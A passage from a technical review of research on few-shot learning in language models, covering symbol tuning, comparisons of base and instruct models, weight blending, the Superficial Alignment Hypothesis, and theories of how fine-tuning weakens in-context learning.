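Further instruction tuning did not improve scores on flipped labels, while symbol tuning at least roughly doubled them. On arbitrary labels, the gains were even larger when the prompt included an instruction, at 9 to 16 points. Symbol tuning also helped on tasks without class labels, such as inferring from a few examples that a rule removes the last item of a list.

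None of the training prompts had flipped labels. Flipped-label scores probably improved because some of the symbols were ordinary words. A model that has learned to infer the meaning of "orange" from the examples may do the same with "negative". An ablation supports this explanation. At every model size, training with only words as symbols gave better flipped-label scores than training with only numbers or only strings of letters. For the 8B model, training with only numbers raised the score from 26.5% to just 33.3%.

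Symbol tuning restored the ability to follow flipped labels only in a limited sense. The symbol-tuned models matched or beat the original PaLM models on flipped labels, but their averages were between 53% and 62%, which Wei, Hou and colleagues concede is not significantly better than guessing. The models followed the examples clearly on a few datasets and inconsistently on the rest. The weakened prior also hurt the smallest model, which lost 6 to 7 points on prompts with normal labels. The larger models gained slightly on those prompts and changed little on general benchmarks, so symbol tuning had not simply erased what they knew.

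### How far the results hold

With 100 test items per dataset, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 5 points on one dataset and about 2 points on an average of six. If the two models' errors are treated as independent, Flan-PaLM-8B's 9.6-point advantage is more than three standard errors, and the gap on flipped labels is about twice as large. Chance in the choice of test items is therefore a poor explanation for either difference.

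The choice of datasets matters more, because a different set of tasks could easily have produced a different average. On arbitrary labels, Flan-PaLM-8B beat PaLM-8B by 28 points on SST-2 but lost to it by 23 on SUBJ. With only one example per class, Flan-PaLM scored close to zero on most datasets, perhaps because it did not treat "foo" and "bar" as possible answers. The flipped-label result had the same direction on every dataset, but it comes from one family of models and one recipe for instruction tuning.

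The closest later comparison is *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025), which tested the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B with eight examples. The table gives accuracy against the true labels on the paper's five two-class datasets, so a low score again means the model followed the flipped examples.

| Dataset | Base, correct labels | Base, flipped | Instruct, correct labels | Instruct, flipped |
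|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 91.9 | 37.4 | 92.5 | 47.4 |
| IMDB (sentiment) | 92.2 | 41.1 | 93.7 | 48.4 |
| ETHOS (hate speech) | 75.2 | 34.6 | 66.8 | 53.7 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 77.3 | 60.1 | 78.4 | 71.6 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 71.1 | 54.4 | 64.6 | 44.7 |

On four of the five datasets, the instruct version held more firmly to the usual labels, as Flan-PaLM did, but on MRPC it held to them less firmly. The differences are mostly modest, and they cannot be attributed to supervised fine-tuning alone because Llama's instruct version also had other post-training. Both versions received the same plain prompts, which may not suit an instruct model. In Liu's experiments, putting the prompt in a chat template greatly reduced the effect of uniform labels on one small Llama instruct model.

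In Krishna Kumar's tests, the base model's accuracy on SST-2 fell from 90.5% without examples to 37.4% with eight flipped ones, which is hard to explain unless it often followed the flipped labels. An 8-billion-parameter model in 2025 could thus override the meaning of labels, which GPT-3 could not do with more than twenty times the parameters. Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size cannot do this, because his "semantic override rate" was exactly zero for all eight models he tested. But that rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, and no answer can do both, so it would be zero for any model.

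Other recent work also provides evidence against a fixed size threshold. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that models with as few as 1.2 billion parameters learned flipped labels to some degree when the answer depended on a text in the prompt. The number of examples also matters. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a model learned to flip its labels for financial news, but needed many more examples than it did to adopt a persona. Examples in the prompt are not always enough, however. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) tested a model with flipped "yes" and "no" labels on a task about whether a series of steps leads back to the start. The model did very badly from examples alone, and much better after fine-tuning with examples in the prompt.

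A related test replaces labelled examples with a stated belief that contradicts what the model would otherwise answer. In most of the comparisons in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026), base models agreed with the belief at least as often as their instruct versions. One exception was Qwen3-8B, whose instruct version agreed 18.1% more than its base version.

Symbol tuning has been tested less directly in models that take speech as input. Agrawal and Ganapathy (2026), in *Definition-Guided In-Context Learning for Zero-Shot Spoken Language Understanding*, compared it with instruction tuning on tasks where the prompt defined each new symbol in words and gave no examples. Symbol tuning did about as well as instruction tuning in one model and much worse in two. These tasks are hard for symbol tuning because it teaches a model to read examples and never shows it a definition. When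 the researchers instead trained on randomly assigned symbols with definitions, the model retained 68% of its performance under definitions that contradicted the labels' usual meaning, compared with 21% after instruction tuning.

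## Base models given examples, compared with their instruct versions

Testing a released base model against its instruct version shows directly which does better on an ordinary task when the prompt contains a few correct examples. However, these tests measure the combined effect of all post-training, because developers rarely publish intermediate checkpoints.

### Eighteen pairs and the models between them

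*Improving INSTRUCT Models for Free* (İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 pairs of open-weight models on 21 few-shot tasks, including exam questions, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and questions about financial tables. Twelve of the tasks came with a single example, and only one came with more than five.

They also built models that lie between the two versions. A base model and its instruct version have the same architecture, so every weight in one has a counterpart in the other. A blend moves all the weights part of the way across:

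$$W_\lambda = W_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,(W_{\text{instruct}} - W_{\text{base}}).$$

Partial adaptation interpolates between the weights of a base model and those of its instruct version, with no further training. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the base model, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the instruct model. If a weight is 0.40 in the base model and 0.48 in the instruct model, then $\lambda = 2/8$ gives 0.42. The researchers tried $\lambda$ in steps of one eighth.

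The Llama-2 70B base model averaged 64.8 on the 21 tasks, and the instruct model averaged 60.9. The best blend, a quarter of the way from base to instruct, scored 65.9. The table gives all 18 results. Its last column compares the best blend with the instruct model on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4o judges how often a model's answers to open-ended requests beat an earlier GPT-4 model's.

| Model | Base | Instruct | Best blend | Best λ | Change in AlpacaEval win rate (points) |
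|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 51.9 | 50.5 | 52.8 | 5/8 | −4.35 |
| Llama-2 70B | 64.8 | 60.9 | 65.9 | 2/8 | −16.64 |
| Llama-3 8B | 59.4 | 58.3 | 61.9 | 4/8 | −15.81 |
| Llama-3 70B | 68.5 | 66.6 | 70.4 | 3/8 | −6.02 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 59.3 | 61.2 | 62.4 | 5/8 | −5.58 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 69.0 | 69.8 | 71.3 | 4/8 | −5.30 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 43.2 | 45.4 | 45.9 | 5/8 | −8.93 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 53.6 | 55.6 | 57.2 | 5/8 | −8.89 |
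| Llama-3.3 70B | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 5/8 | −0.93 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 56.6 | 53.3 | 58.6 | 2/8 | −6.73 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 57.1 | 58.9 | 59.5 | 6/8 | −1.57 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 62.5 | 63.1 | 64.1 | 5/8 | −5.70 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 62.2 | 61.4 | 63.2 | 3/8 | −14.48 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 67.4 | 65.1 | 67.4 | 0 | not tested |
| Gemma-2 9B | 57.6 | 58.2 | 59.6 | 4/8 | −6.52 |
| OLMo 7B | 51.1 | 49.1 | 52.7 | 5/8 | −6.79 |
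| OLMo 2 7B | 55.7 | 55.4 | 57.9 | 4/8 | −7.41 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 60.2 | 61.1 | 61.5 | 6/8 | −3.98 |

The best $\lambda$ was below 1 for every model. In 17 cases the best blend beat both the base and instruct models; the exception was Mixtral 8x22B, where nothing beat the base model. All 17 of these blends did worse than the instruct model on AlpacaEval, though larger models could sometimes avoid most of this loss with a higher $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 5/8$, Llama-2 70B kept at least 99% of its win rate and scored 5.9% higher than the instruct model on the few-shot tasks. That works out to a score of about 64.5, just below the base model's.

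In the first two columns, the base and instruct versions each win nine comparisons, and the base models score 0.3 points higher on average. So the study does not show that instruct models are generally worse at few-shot tasks, at least when the tasks have definite answers.

The outcome seems to depend on the post-training recipe. Llama-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B have almost equal base scores, 59.4 and 59.3, but post-training lowered Llama-3's score by about a point and raised Llama-3.1's by about two. The two versions of Mistral 7B differ in the same way. Most of the wins for base models come from earlier releases, which may be because developers later learned to avoid some of the losses.

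### Why a blend can beat both parents

It's tempting to conclude that post-training damages few-shot learning and that blending repairs part of the damage. But a blend can come out ahead even if post-training did no damage at all. Suppose its score follows a straight line between the parents' scores, plus a bulge of size $c$:

$$S(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,S_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,S_{\text{instruct}} + c\,\lambda(1-\lambda).$$

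When $c$ is larger than the gap between the parents' scores, the highest score lies strictly between the parents, and exactly halfway if they score the same. For Llama-2 70B, the straight line gives 63.8 at $\lambda = 2/8$, and the actual score is 65.9, about two points higher. The scores evidently bulge above the line, but several things could cause this.

İrsoy and colleagues suggest that post-training makes a model forget some of its pretraining or makes it too talkative for tasks that need a short, exact answer. Moving the model part of the way back toward the base model might undo these side effects while keeping some useful skills. Talkativeness cannot explain all of the decline, because Llama-2 70B also fell from 69.2 to 63.6 on MMLU after post-training. On that test, the researchers compared the probabilities of the allowed answers, so the model did not have to write anything.

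Forgetting could explain that fall, but so could the prompts. They were plain text without a chat template, and a blend may depend less on the template than an instruct model does. The bulge may also have little to do with post-training itself, since averaging the weights of two related models can cancel some of the errors peculiar to each. One could separate these explanations by repeating the blending with a model that has had only SFT, with and without its chat template. İrsoy and colleagues leave the cause to future work.

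The way they chose $\lambda$ also favours the blends, because they picked the best of nine values using the same tasks on which they report the score. Seven of the nine values produce blends, so if $\lambda$ made no difference, the highest score would still fall on a blend for about 14 of the 18 models by chance. The actual count of 17 is therefore less impressive than it sounds. The size of the gains is better evidence. The best blend beat its better parent by more than a point for 11 models, and by 2.5 points for Llama-3 8B.

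### Grade-school maths with and without examples

Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* They tested base and instruct models on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school word problems, and asked for step-by-step reasoning. The scores below are the percentages of problems that each model answered correctly in at least one of 20 attempts.

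| Model | Base, zero-shot | Instruct, zero-shot | Base, 8 examples | Instruct, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 56.7 | 61.9 | 73.9 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.7 | 67.0 | 96.2 | 97.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 90.8 | 58.2 | 95.4 | 91.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6 | 69.9 | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.9 | 67.6 | 97.9 | 95.8 |

Without examples, the base version scored higher than the instruct version in seven of the eight pairs in the full results, by up to 32.67 points for Llama3-70B. With eight examples, the two versions scored within four points of each other in every pair except Llama-3B. Munjal and colleagues suggest that instruct models rely more on particular patterns in the prompt than on their own reasoning.

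The instruct versions' scores without examples are too low to be believable measures of ability. The same instruct version of DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 95.2% of Math-500, a set of harder problems, so almost a third of grade-school problems are unlikely to be too hard for it.

The two versions did not take the same test. For each base model, the researchers started one attempt from each of the 20 most probable first tokens, which produced 20 quite different solutions. They sampled the instruct models at a temperature of 0.05, which makes the 20 attempts nearly identical. This matters a great deal when one right answer is enough. If a model is right on a share $p$ of independent attempts, its chance of at least one success is

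$$1 - (1-p)^{20},$$

which is about 99% for $p = 0.2$. A model that repeats the same solution 20 times gets hardly any benefit.

The answer formats also differed. An instruct model had to return a single JSON object, a fixed structure that programs can read, with its reasoning in one field and a short answer in another. A base model could write freely, and a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, then extracted the answer from the text.

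The sampling explains part of the base models' advantage, but not why eight examples removed it, since the researchers say they kept their settings consistent within comparisons. Format is a likelier reason, because the examples may have shown the instruct models how to lay out their reasoning and answers so that a program could read them. The researchers' Math-500 results show that a base model's lead can depend heavily on the grading program. The base version of Qwen3-14B led by 10.8 points under one program and by 0.8 under another.

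Munjal and colleagues also found that base models usually did better on MedCalc, a test of clinical calculations. Some of those scores are odd. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B got 93.3% on diagnosis questions, while the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model, got 68.3%. Twenty varied guesses may often include the right answer to questions of this kind. Two other base models have identical scores in six of the seven categories, which could be a copying error.

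Munjal and colleagues make no claim about which part of post-training causes the differences, and they leave a comparison with identical sampling to future work. Their GSM8K scores suggest caution in interpreting the gain from examples, since an instruct model can gain 33 points from eight examples simply because its score without them was misleadingly low.

### The claim that fine-tuning is superficial

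If a base model does this well with a suitable prompt, fine-tuning may teach it little beyond how to present its answers. *LIMA* (2023) calls this idea the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment (the training that turns a base model into an assistant) teaches it which formats to use with users.

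If the hypothesis is right, a small amount of fine-tuning data should be enough. LIMA tested this by fine-tuning a LLaMA base model on 1,000 prompts on varied subjects, with responses all in the style of a helpful assistant. People rated the model's answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, according to a summary in *OpenScholar* (2024), a paper on a system that answers questions using scientific literature.

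This result fits the hypothesis but doesn't establish it. A thousand examples cannot teach a model many new facts, but they might change how it uses the facts it has. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that such studies show that superficial methods can align a model to a certain degree, but don't measure how much of alignment is superficial.

The hypothesis is also hard to test because its terms are vague. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that supporters have offered three kinds of evidence: fine-tuning on few examples, changing few parameters, and using a prompt alone. These need not go together, since a change to very few parameters could still require a large dataset. The paper also argues that nobody has defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely, and that critics have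 exploited this to challenge the hypothesis.

A more direct approach is to look at which words fine-tuning changes. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, did this for base models that they fine-tuned themselves, with no preference training or reinforcement learning. They used a method from earlier work:

1. The fine-tuned model writes an answer, always choosing its most probable token.
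2. At each position, the base model receives the question and the answer so far.
3. The researchers record where the base model ranks the token that the fine-tuned model chose.

If the base model ranks the token the fine-tuned model chooses first, fine-tuning has not changed the choice. If the base model ranks that token below third, the token counts as shifted.

How superficial the changes were depended on the kind of fine-tuning. With LoRA, which trains a small correction to the original weights without changing them, the base and instruct models made mostly the same predictions. The differences were concentrated in the first 5% of each sentence, and more fine-tuning data hardly increased them. Full fine-tuning, which can adjust every weight, produced much larger differences, spread more evenly through each sentence. Ghosh and colleagues found that it also made answers less accurate, partly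 because models reused words from similar items in the fine-tuning data. The researchers used the same learning rate for both methods, though, so the LoRA models may simply have learned less.

Token-by-token agreement between the two models can also make a change look smaller than it is, because the base model predicts each token from the fine-tuned model's preceding words. A base model can often sensibly continue an answer that opens with "Here are three ways to do this", but it might never have opened that way on its own. A few changed tokens at the start can therefore determine whether the user gets an answer at all.

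### Three examples in place of fine-tuning

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) introduced URIAL, a method that puts the same text before every request and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The text contains rules for an assistant and three questions with carefully written answers. Each answer begins by welcoming the question, goes through the main points and ends with a summary. The paper claims that, with this prompt, the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B outperformed versions trained with SFT, or with SFT and reinforcement learning.

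*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with more models. It used MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 scores a model's answers to a request and a follow-up, each out of 10.

| Model | First answer: base + URIAL | First answer: instruct | Follow-up: base + URIAL | Follow-up: instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
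| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

On first answers, URIAL still beat the instruct versions of Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B v0.1, both of which were in the original study. It lost to the instruct version of every other model tested, and on follow-ups it lost to all the instruct versions. The original claim seems to have depended on which models the researchers chose. The instruct versions here had training beyond SFT, so the table doesn't show which stage of training gave them their lead.

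The three examples also contributed less than they appeared to. The URIAL experiments used the most probable next token at every step and penalized repetition. With the same settings, Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 with no examples and 7.00 with URIAL. The base model was far more sensitive to these settings than the instruct model. This suggests that fine-tuning makes good answers more robust to random sampling, a benefit that disappears when the most probable token is always used.

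Zhao and colleagues then altered the examples, as Min, Lyu and colleagues had done for classification. Llama-3.1-8B scored 7.81 on first answers with six correct examples, 6.98 with the answers but no questions, and 6.25 with an empty prompt. So the style of the answers is useful by itself. But when each answer followed the wrong question, the score fell to 2.13. Random labels do little harm in many classification tasks, where the set of allowed answers stays the same. In an open-ended prompt, mismatched pairs may teach the model to give irrelevant replies.

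Scores for first answers levelled off after 10 to 30 examples, and for Llama-3.1-8B they declined slightly beyond 100. Using a search to choose a fourth example by its effect on MT-Bench raised that model's score on the benchmark from 6.95 to 7.61, still well below its instruct version's score. The prompts from this search helped less consistently on AlpacaEval.

The experiment that isolates SFT used the same data for prompting and fine-tuning. Researchers took up to 4,000 high-quality question-answer pairs and either put some in a base model's prompt or fine-tuned the model on them. For Mistral-7B v0.2, the two methods gave almost the same first-answer scores with up to 50 pairs, and scores from fine-tuning kept improving with more. Llama-3.1-8B did better with 3 to 30 pairs in the prompt than after fine-tuning on the same number. It had to be fine-tuned on 2,000 to 4,000 pairs to match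 its performance with 20 or 30 in the prompt.

Results differed for follow-up questions. All the pairs were single exchanges, yet fine-tuning on them improved answers to follow-ups, while adding more of them to the prompt made those answers worse than the base model's. Two-turn examples partly fixed this, raising Llama-3.1-8B from 5.31 to as much as 6.71, compared with 7.73 for its instruct version. Examples in a prompt can therefore replace a small round of SFT for requests that resemble them, but fine-tuning on the same data generalizes better to a situation the data don't cover.

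### What 90 fine-tuned models have in common

MT-Bench rewards good presentation, so it is a weak test of whether fine-tuning adds abilities. In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) instead used tasks with known answers. They fine-tuned 90 models from base versions of Llama-2 and Mistral, with no other post-training. Their standard training set had 20,000 items written as FLAN-style instructions without examples. They then tested the fine-tuned models zero-shot and the base models with examples.

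The table gives some results for Llama-2 13B, averaged over three training runs. In SNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and in QNLI, whether a sentence answers a question. SocialIQA has questions about everyday social situations, and in the tracking task the model must work out who holds an object after a series of swaps.

| Task | In the fine-tuning data? | Chance | Base, zero-shot | Base, with examples | Fine-tuned, zero-shot |
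|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | yes | 33 | 33.9 | 37.0 | 80.7 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | yes | 50 | 41.8 | 65.1 | 82.3 |
| QNLI | similar tasks | 50 | 51.5 | 51.3 | 61.7 |
| StoryCloze (story endings) | similar tasks | 50 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 81.6 |
| SocialIQA | no | 33 | 36.9 | 63.7 | 61.1 |
| GSM8K | no | – | 0.7 | 58.2 | 51.0 |
| Tracking objects | no | 14 | 14.6 | 14.0 | 13.2 |

Bigoulaeva and colleagues found a statistically significant correlation across tasks between the fine-tuned models' scores and the scores of base models given examples. Their averages for all 21 tasks on Llama-2 13B give a rank correlation of about 0.68, where 1 would mean that the tasks rank in the same order of difficulty for both models. The researchers infer that fine-tuned models have fundamentally the same limits as base models, set by the pretraining data.

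Part of this correlation comes from differences between the tasks, not from the models' ability. Translation scores are low for almost any model because of the metric, and guessing gets 50% on a yes-or-no question but only 14% on a question with seven options. Even the base model without examples, which is mostly guessing, has a rank correlation of about 0.46 with the fine-tuned model. But on the 14 tasks with a clear chance level, the correlation is still about 0.70 after that level is subtracted from both scores.

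So the base model's few-shot score helps predict which tasks the fine-tuned model will do well on, but it is much less useful for predicting how well. The correlation would be perfect even if fine-tuning added 30 points on every task. On SNLI, the base model stayed close to chance when given examples, while fine-tuning took it above 80%. The model may already have had the ability and needed better prompting, or the 20,000 training items may have taught it something new. The correlation is consistent with both explanations, and the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is too vague about what "capabilities" are to help choose between them.

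A correlation also can't show that two models solve tasks in the same way, because some tasks are harder than others, and even models with different pretraining would probably agree to some extent on which ones. It would be stronger evidence if a fine-tuned Llama resembled its own base model more closely than it resembled Mistral's. Bigoulaeva and colleagues suggest that their findings make concerns about an existential threat from language models look overstated, but light fine-tuning of models with at most 13 billion parameters is far too little evidence for that.

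They also trained models to write two examples of a task before answering, and then gave those invented examples to the base model. On GSM8K, which was not in the training data, the invented examples raised the base model's score from 0.7% to 52.0%, close to the 58.2% it reached with real ones. This supports the idea that fine-tuning and examples can bring out some of the same ability. But the method failed on DART, where the model turns structured data into text. The base model scored 13.2 there with invented examples and 62.4 with real ones.

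On all six of the tasks furthest from the fine-tuning data, the base model with examples in its prompt beat the fine-tuned model without them, by 0.8 to 7.2 points. Without the fine-tuned model's few-shot scores, we can't tell whether it had become worse at using examples or simply needed some.

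## Why training without examples can weaken few-shot learning

A fine-tuned model may do badly on few-shot prompts because it can no longer use the examples, or because something else interferes, such as a habit of answering in one format. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (Lee, Sohn and Lee, 2026) shows how training without examples could destroy the ability to use examples. It studies a model small enough to solve exactly for its best weights.

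### Regression from a prompt

The tasks are linear regressions. Each task has a hidden vector $\theta$ of $d$ numbers. An input $x$ is another vector of $d$ numbers, drawn at random with mean zero, and its answer is

$$y = \theta \cdot x + \text{noise}.$$

If $\theta = (2, -1)$, the input $(1, 3)$ has the answer $-1$, apart from noise. A few-shot prompt contains $n$ inputs with their answers, all from the same task, and then a new input without its answer. A zero-shot prompt contains only the new input, and that input carries no information about $\theta$.

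The model is a single attention layer. In attention, the query and key matrices determine how much weight each position in the prompt receives, and the value matrix determines what information comes from it. Standard attention passes the weights through a softmax function, which makes them positive and sum to 1. Linear attention leaves this step out. Without the entries that are zero in all of the paper's solutions, the prediction is

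$$\hat y = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1} (v \cdot x_i + w\,y_i)\,(q + x_i^\top A\, x).$$

The last term of the sum is the new input, with its unknown answer set to 0. The vector $v$ and the number $w$ are parts of the value matrix, and $q$ and $A$ are parts of the query-key matrix.

Pretraining minimises the squared error on few-shot prompts, with a new $\theta$ each time. If the prompts are long and the entries of $x$ are uncorrelated with variance 1, the best weights are $v = 0$, $w = 1$, $q = 0$ and $A = I$, the identity matrix. The formula becomes

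$$\hat y = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x).$$

Each example contributes its answer, weighted by how well its input lines up with the new one. With no examples, the sum is empty, so the prediction is 0. This is the best guess, since $\theta$ is as likely to point in any direction as in the opposite one. The average of $y_i x_i$ is the average of $(\theta \cdot x_i)\,x_i$ plus noise. With many examples, the noise cancels out and this average approaches $\theta$, so the prediction approaches $\theta \cdot x$, the right answer.

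A few examples can produce a larger error than none. With $d = 10$, $|\theta| = 1$ and no noise, the formula gives a mean squared error of 1 without examples, 3 with one example, 1 with nine, and about 0.11 with a hundred. Lee and colleagues attribute the initial increase to pretraining on prompts of a single large size, and say it may not persist if pretraining also includes shorter prompts.

### Four training regimes

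The model is then fine-tuned to improve its zero-shot predictions on one target task, $\theta_0$. The table applies the paper's theorems to a case with $d = 10$, uncorrelated inputs with variance 1, $|\theta_0| = 1$, no noise and unlimited examples. A model that always answers 0 has an error of 1. The task $-\theta_0$ has the same answers as $\theta_0$ but with opposite signs.

| Training | Zero-shot error on $\theta_0$ | Few-shot error on $\theta_0$ | Few-shot error on $-\theta_0$ |
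|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All parameters, zero-shot loss | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Value matrix only, zero-shot loss | 0.143 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Value matrix only, zero-shot and few-shot loss | 0.143 | 0 | 0.020 |

A zero-shot prompt has only one position, so the prediction is

$$\hat y = (v \cdot x)\,(q + x^\top A\,x).$$

The right answer, $\theta_0 \cdot x$, is linear in $x$. With the pretrained $A = I$ and $q = 0$, the model can only produce $(v \cdot x)\,|x|^2$, which is too large for long inputs or too small for short ones, whatever $v$ is. If every parameter can change, training can remove the error completely by setting $A = 0$, $v = c\,\theta_0$ and $q = 1/c$ for some positive number $c$. But $A$ is what compared the new input with the examples. Without it, every position gets the same weight, and the few-shot prediction becomes

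$$\hat y = \frac{1}{n+1}\left[\theta_0 \cdot x + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\theta_0 \cdot x_i + \frac{y_i}{c}\right)\right].$$

The contributions of the examples average out to zero, and the correct term, $\theta_0 \cdot x$, is divided by $n+1$. With nine examples, it is a tenth of its proper size. The error therefore rises towards 1 even on the task the model was trained for. The zero-shot loss does not prevent this, because its prompts contain no examples.

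Freezing the query-key matrix keeps $A = I$. The best available $v$ is then $\theta_0/(d+4)$, which leaves a zero-shot error of $2/(d+4)$, or 0.143. With many examples, the prediction tends to

$$\left(w\,\theta + \frac{\theta_0}{d+4}\right)\cdot x.$$

The zero-shot loss does not depend on $w$, because $w$ multiplies an answer that is set to 0. If $w$ stays at 1, the few-shot prediction is off by $\theta_0/14$ on every task, and the squared error is $1/196$, or about 0.005.

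Adding a few-shot loss on $\theta_0$ lowers $w$ to $13/14$. On the target task, the examples now supply $13/14$ of the answer and the value matrix supplies the rest, so the error disappears. On $-\theta_0$, the two parts have opposite signs, so the prediction misses by $2/14$, a squared error of 0.020. In general, tuning $w$ for the target task causes more error on tasks that are less similar to it.

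MetaICL's gains on unseen tasks are consistent with this. Its few-shot training prompts came from dozens of datasets, so the model could not rely on memorizing the answer to a single task.

### Value-matrix tuning in a language model

Lee and colleagues trained the small model on simulated data, and its errors were close to those predicted. They then tried the same kinds of fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using 1,000 humanities questions from MMLU with worked reasoning written by another model. They applied LoRA to different attention matrices and tested the resulting models on humanities and STEM (science and mathematics). The table gives accuracy in per cent.

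| Matrices tuned | Humanities, zero-shot | Humanities, 7 examples | STEM, zero-shot | STEM, 7 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 63.62 | 70.13 | 70.69 | 71.77 |
| Query, key and value | 69.30 | 66.06 | 68.27 | 66.72 |
| Key only | 66.42 | 69.06 | 70.76 | 74.07 |
| Value only | 70.21 | 67.75 | 65.22 | 71.35 |
| Value only, with few-shot loss | 69.62 | 68.36 | 52.25 | 65.29 |

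As the theory predicts, tuning all three matrices raised zero-shot accuracy on humanities questions and lowered few-shot accuracy. Tuning only the value matrix raised zero-shot accuracy slightly more and lowered few-shot accuracy less, by 2.38 points compared with 4.07. On STEM questions, it barely lowered few-shot accuracy.

Tuning only the key matrix preserved few-shot accuracy better than tuning the values did, and even improved it on STEM. This fits the explanation less well, because the keys help determine which examples receive weight, so tuning them should endanger few-shot learning. But tuning the keys also raised zero-shot humanities accuracy by only 2.81 points, so it may have harmed few-shot learning less because it changed the model less. Comparing the matrices at equal zero-shot gains would test this.

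The few-shot loss helped less than the theory suggests. It raised few-shot humanities accuracy by 0.61 points over value-only tuning, but accuracy was still below the starting model's. Zero-shot accuracy on STEM fell by more than 18 points. In the linear model, the few-shot loss changes only $w$, which has no effect on zero-shot predictions, so the theory does not explain this fall.

The test set had only 1,000 questions across four subject areas. If the areas were equally large, the standard error for each score would be about three points, and several of these differences could be due to chance. The much smaller errors in the paper come from repeating the test on the same questions. The starting model was also an instruct model, so the experiment does not show what a first round of fine-tuning does to a base model. In another test, the models had to estimate the number of words in a question,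 which the starting model could barely do without examples. With seven examples, value-only tuning did only slightly better than full tuning, scoring 47.76% compared with 46.57%.

The theory covers one layer of linear attention, without the rest of a language model, fine-tuned on a single task. The layer is pretrained directly on few-shot regression. The failure on the target task also depends on dividing by the number of positions. Softmax attention could in principle put nearly all its weight on the new input and keep the memorised answer intact.

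### Learning the output format first

A fine-tuned model may also fail simply because it gives every answer in the format of its training data. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) call this format specialisation in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*. They fine-tuned mT5 XXL, a multilingual model with 13 billion parameters, on RTE, a natural language inference dataset with the answers "True" and "False". During training, they tested it on other tasks with an example in the prompt.

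After 300 training steps, 90% of the model's answers to TriviaQA questions were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, more than 99% of its answers to prompts asking for a German translation were also "True" or "False".

The researchers shuffled the RTE labels to see when the model learned the format. With shuffled labels, the inputs give no clue to the answer, so training can teach only that the answer is one of two words. At the start, the updates from the shuffled and real data pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity near 1. After 400 steps, the similarity had dropped to about 0.2. The earliest updates therefore mostly taught the model the format.

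Their remedy, ProMoT, trains in two stages. The first stage leaves the model unchanged and trains a soft prompt, a short series of vectors placed before the input. The second freezes the soft prompt and trains the model with it still attached. Because the soft prompt already supplies the format, the second stage is less likely to build the format into the model's weights. The user then removes the soft prompt for tasks with a different format. The table gives scores with one example in the prompt.

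| Test task and metric | Pretrained | Standard fine-tuning on RTE | ProMoT on RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB (natural language inference), accuracy (%) | 46.43 | 73.21 | 66.07 |
| TriviaQA, exact match (%) | 17.58 | 0.15 | 17.64 |
| WebQuestions, exact match (%) | 9.70 | 0.05 | 11.07 |
| XSum (summarisation), ROUGE-2 | 6.41 | 0.00 | 7.02 |

ProMoT reached 92.78% on RTE itself, compared with 92.06% for standard fine-tuning. It did not prevent every loss. With four examples, the score for translation into German fell from 8.83 before fine-tuning to 3.69 after ProMoT and to zero after standard fine-tuning.

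In a control experiment, Wang, Si and colleagues put a worked RTE example before every training input and otherwise fine-tuned the model as usual. The model then scored 0.03% on TriviaQA and zero on WebQuestions, translation and summarisation. So including examples did not protect performance on other tasks when the examples all had the same format as the target. Training the soft prompt and the model together, instead of in two stages, also failed to protect it, so the order of the stages matters.

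Format specialisation is a convincing explanation for damage this severe, but it probably matters less when the training data are varied. Adding just one more task helped. After standard fine-tuning on a mixture of RTE and English-to-French translation, the model scored 15.76% on TriviaQA with one example and kept its original 9.70% on WebQuestions, though it still nearly failed at summarisation. Instruction-tuning collections contain many more formats, so any weakness that remains after training on them is less likely to come from one dominant output format.

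### Chat templates and attention to the prompt

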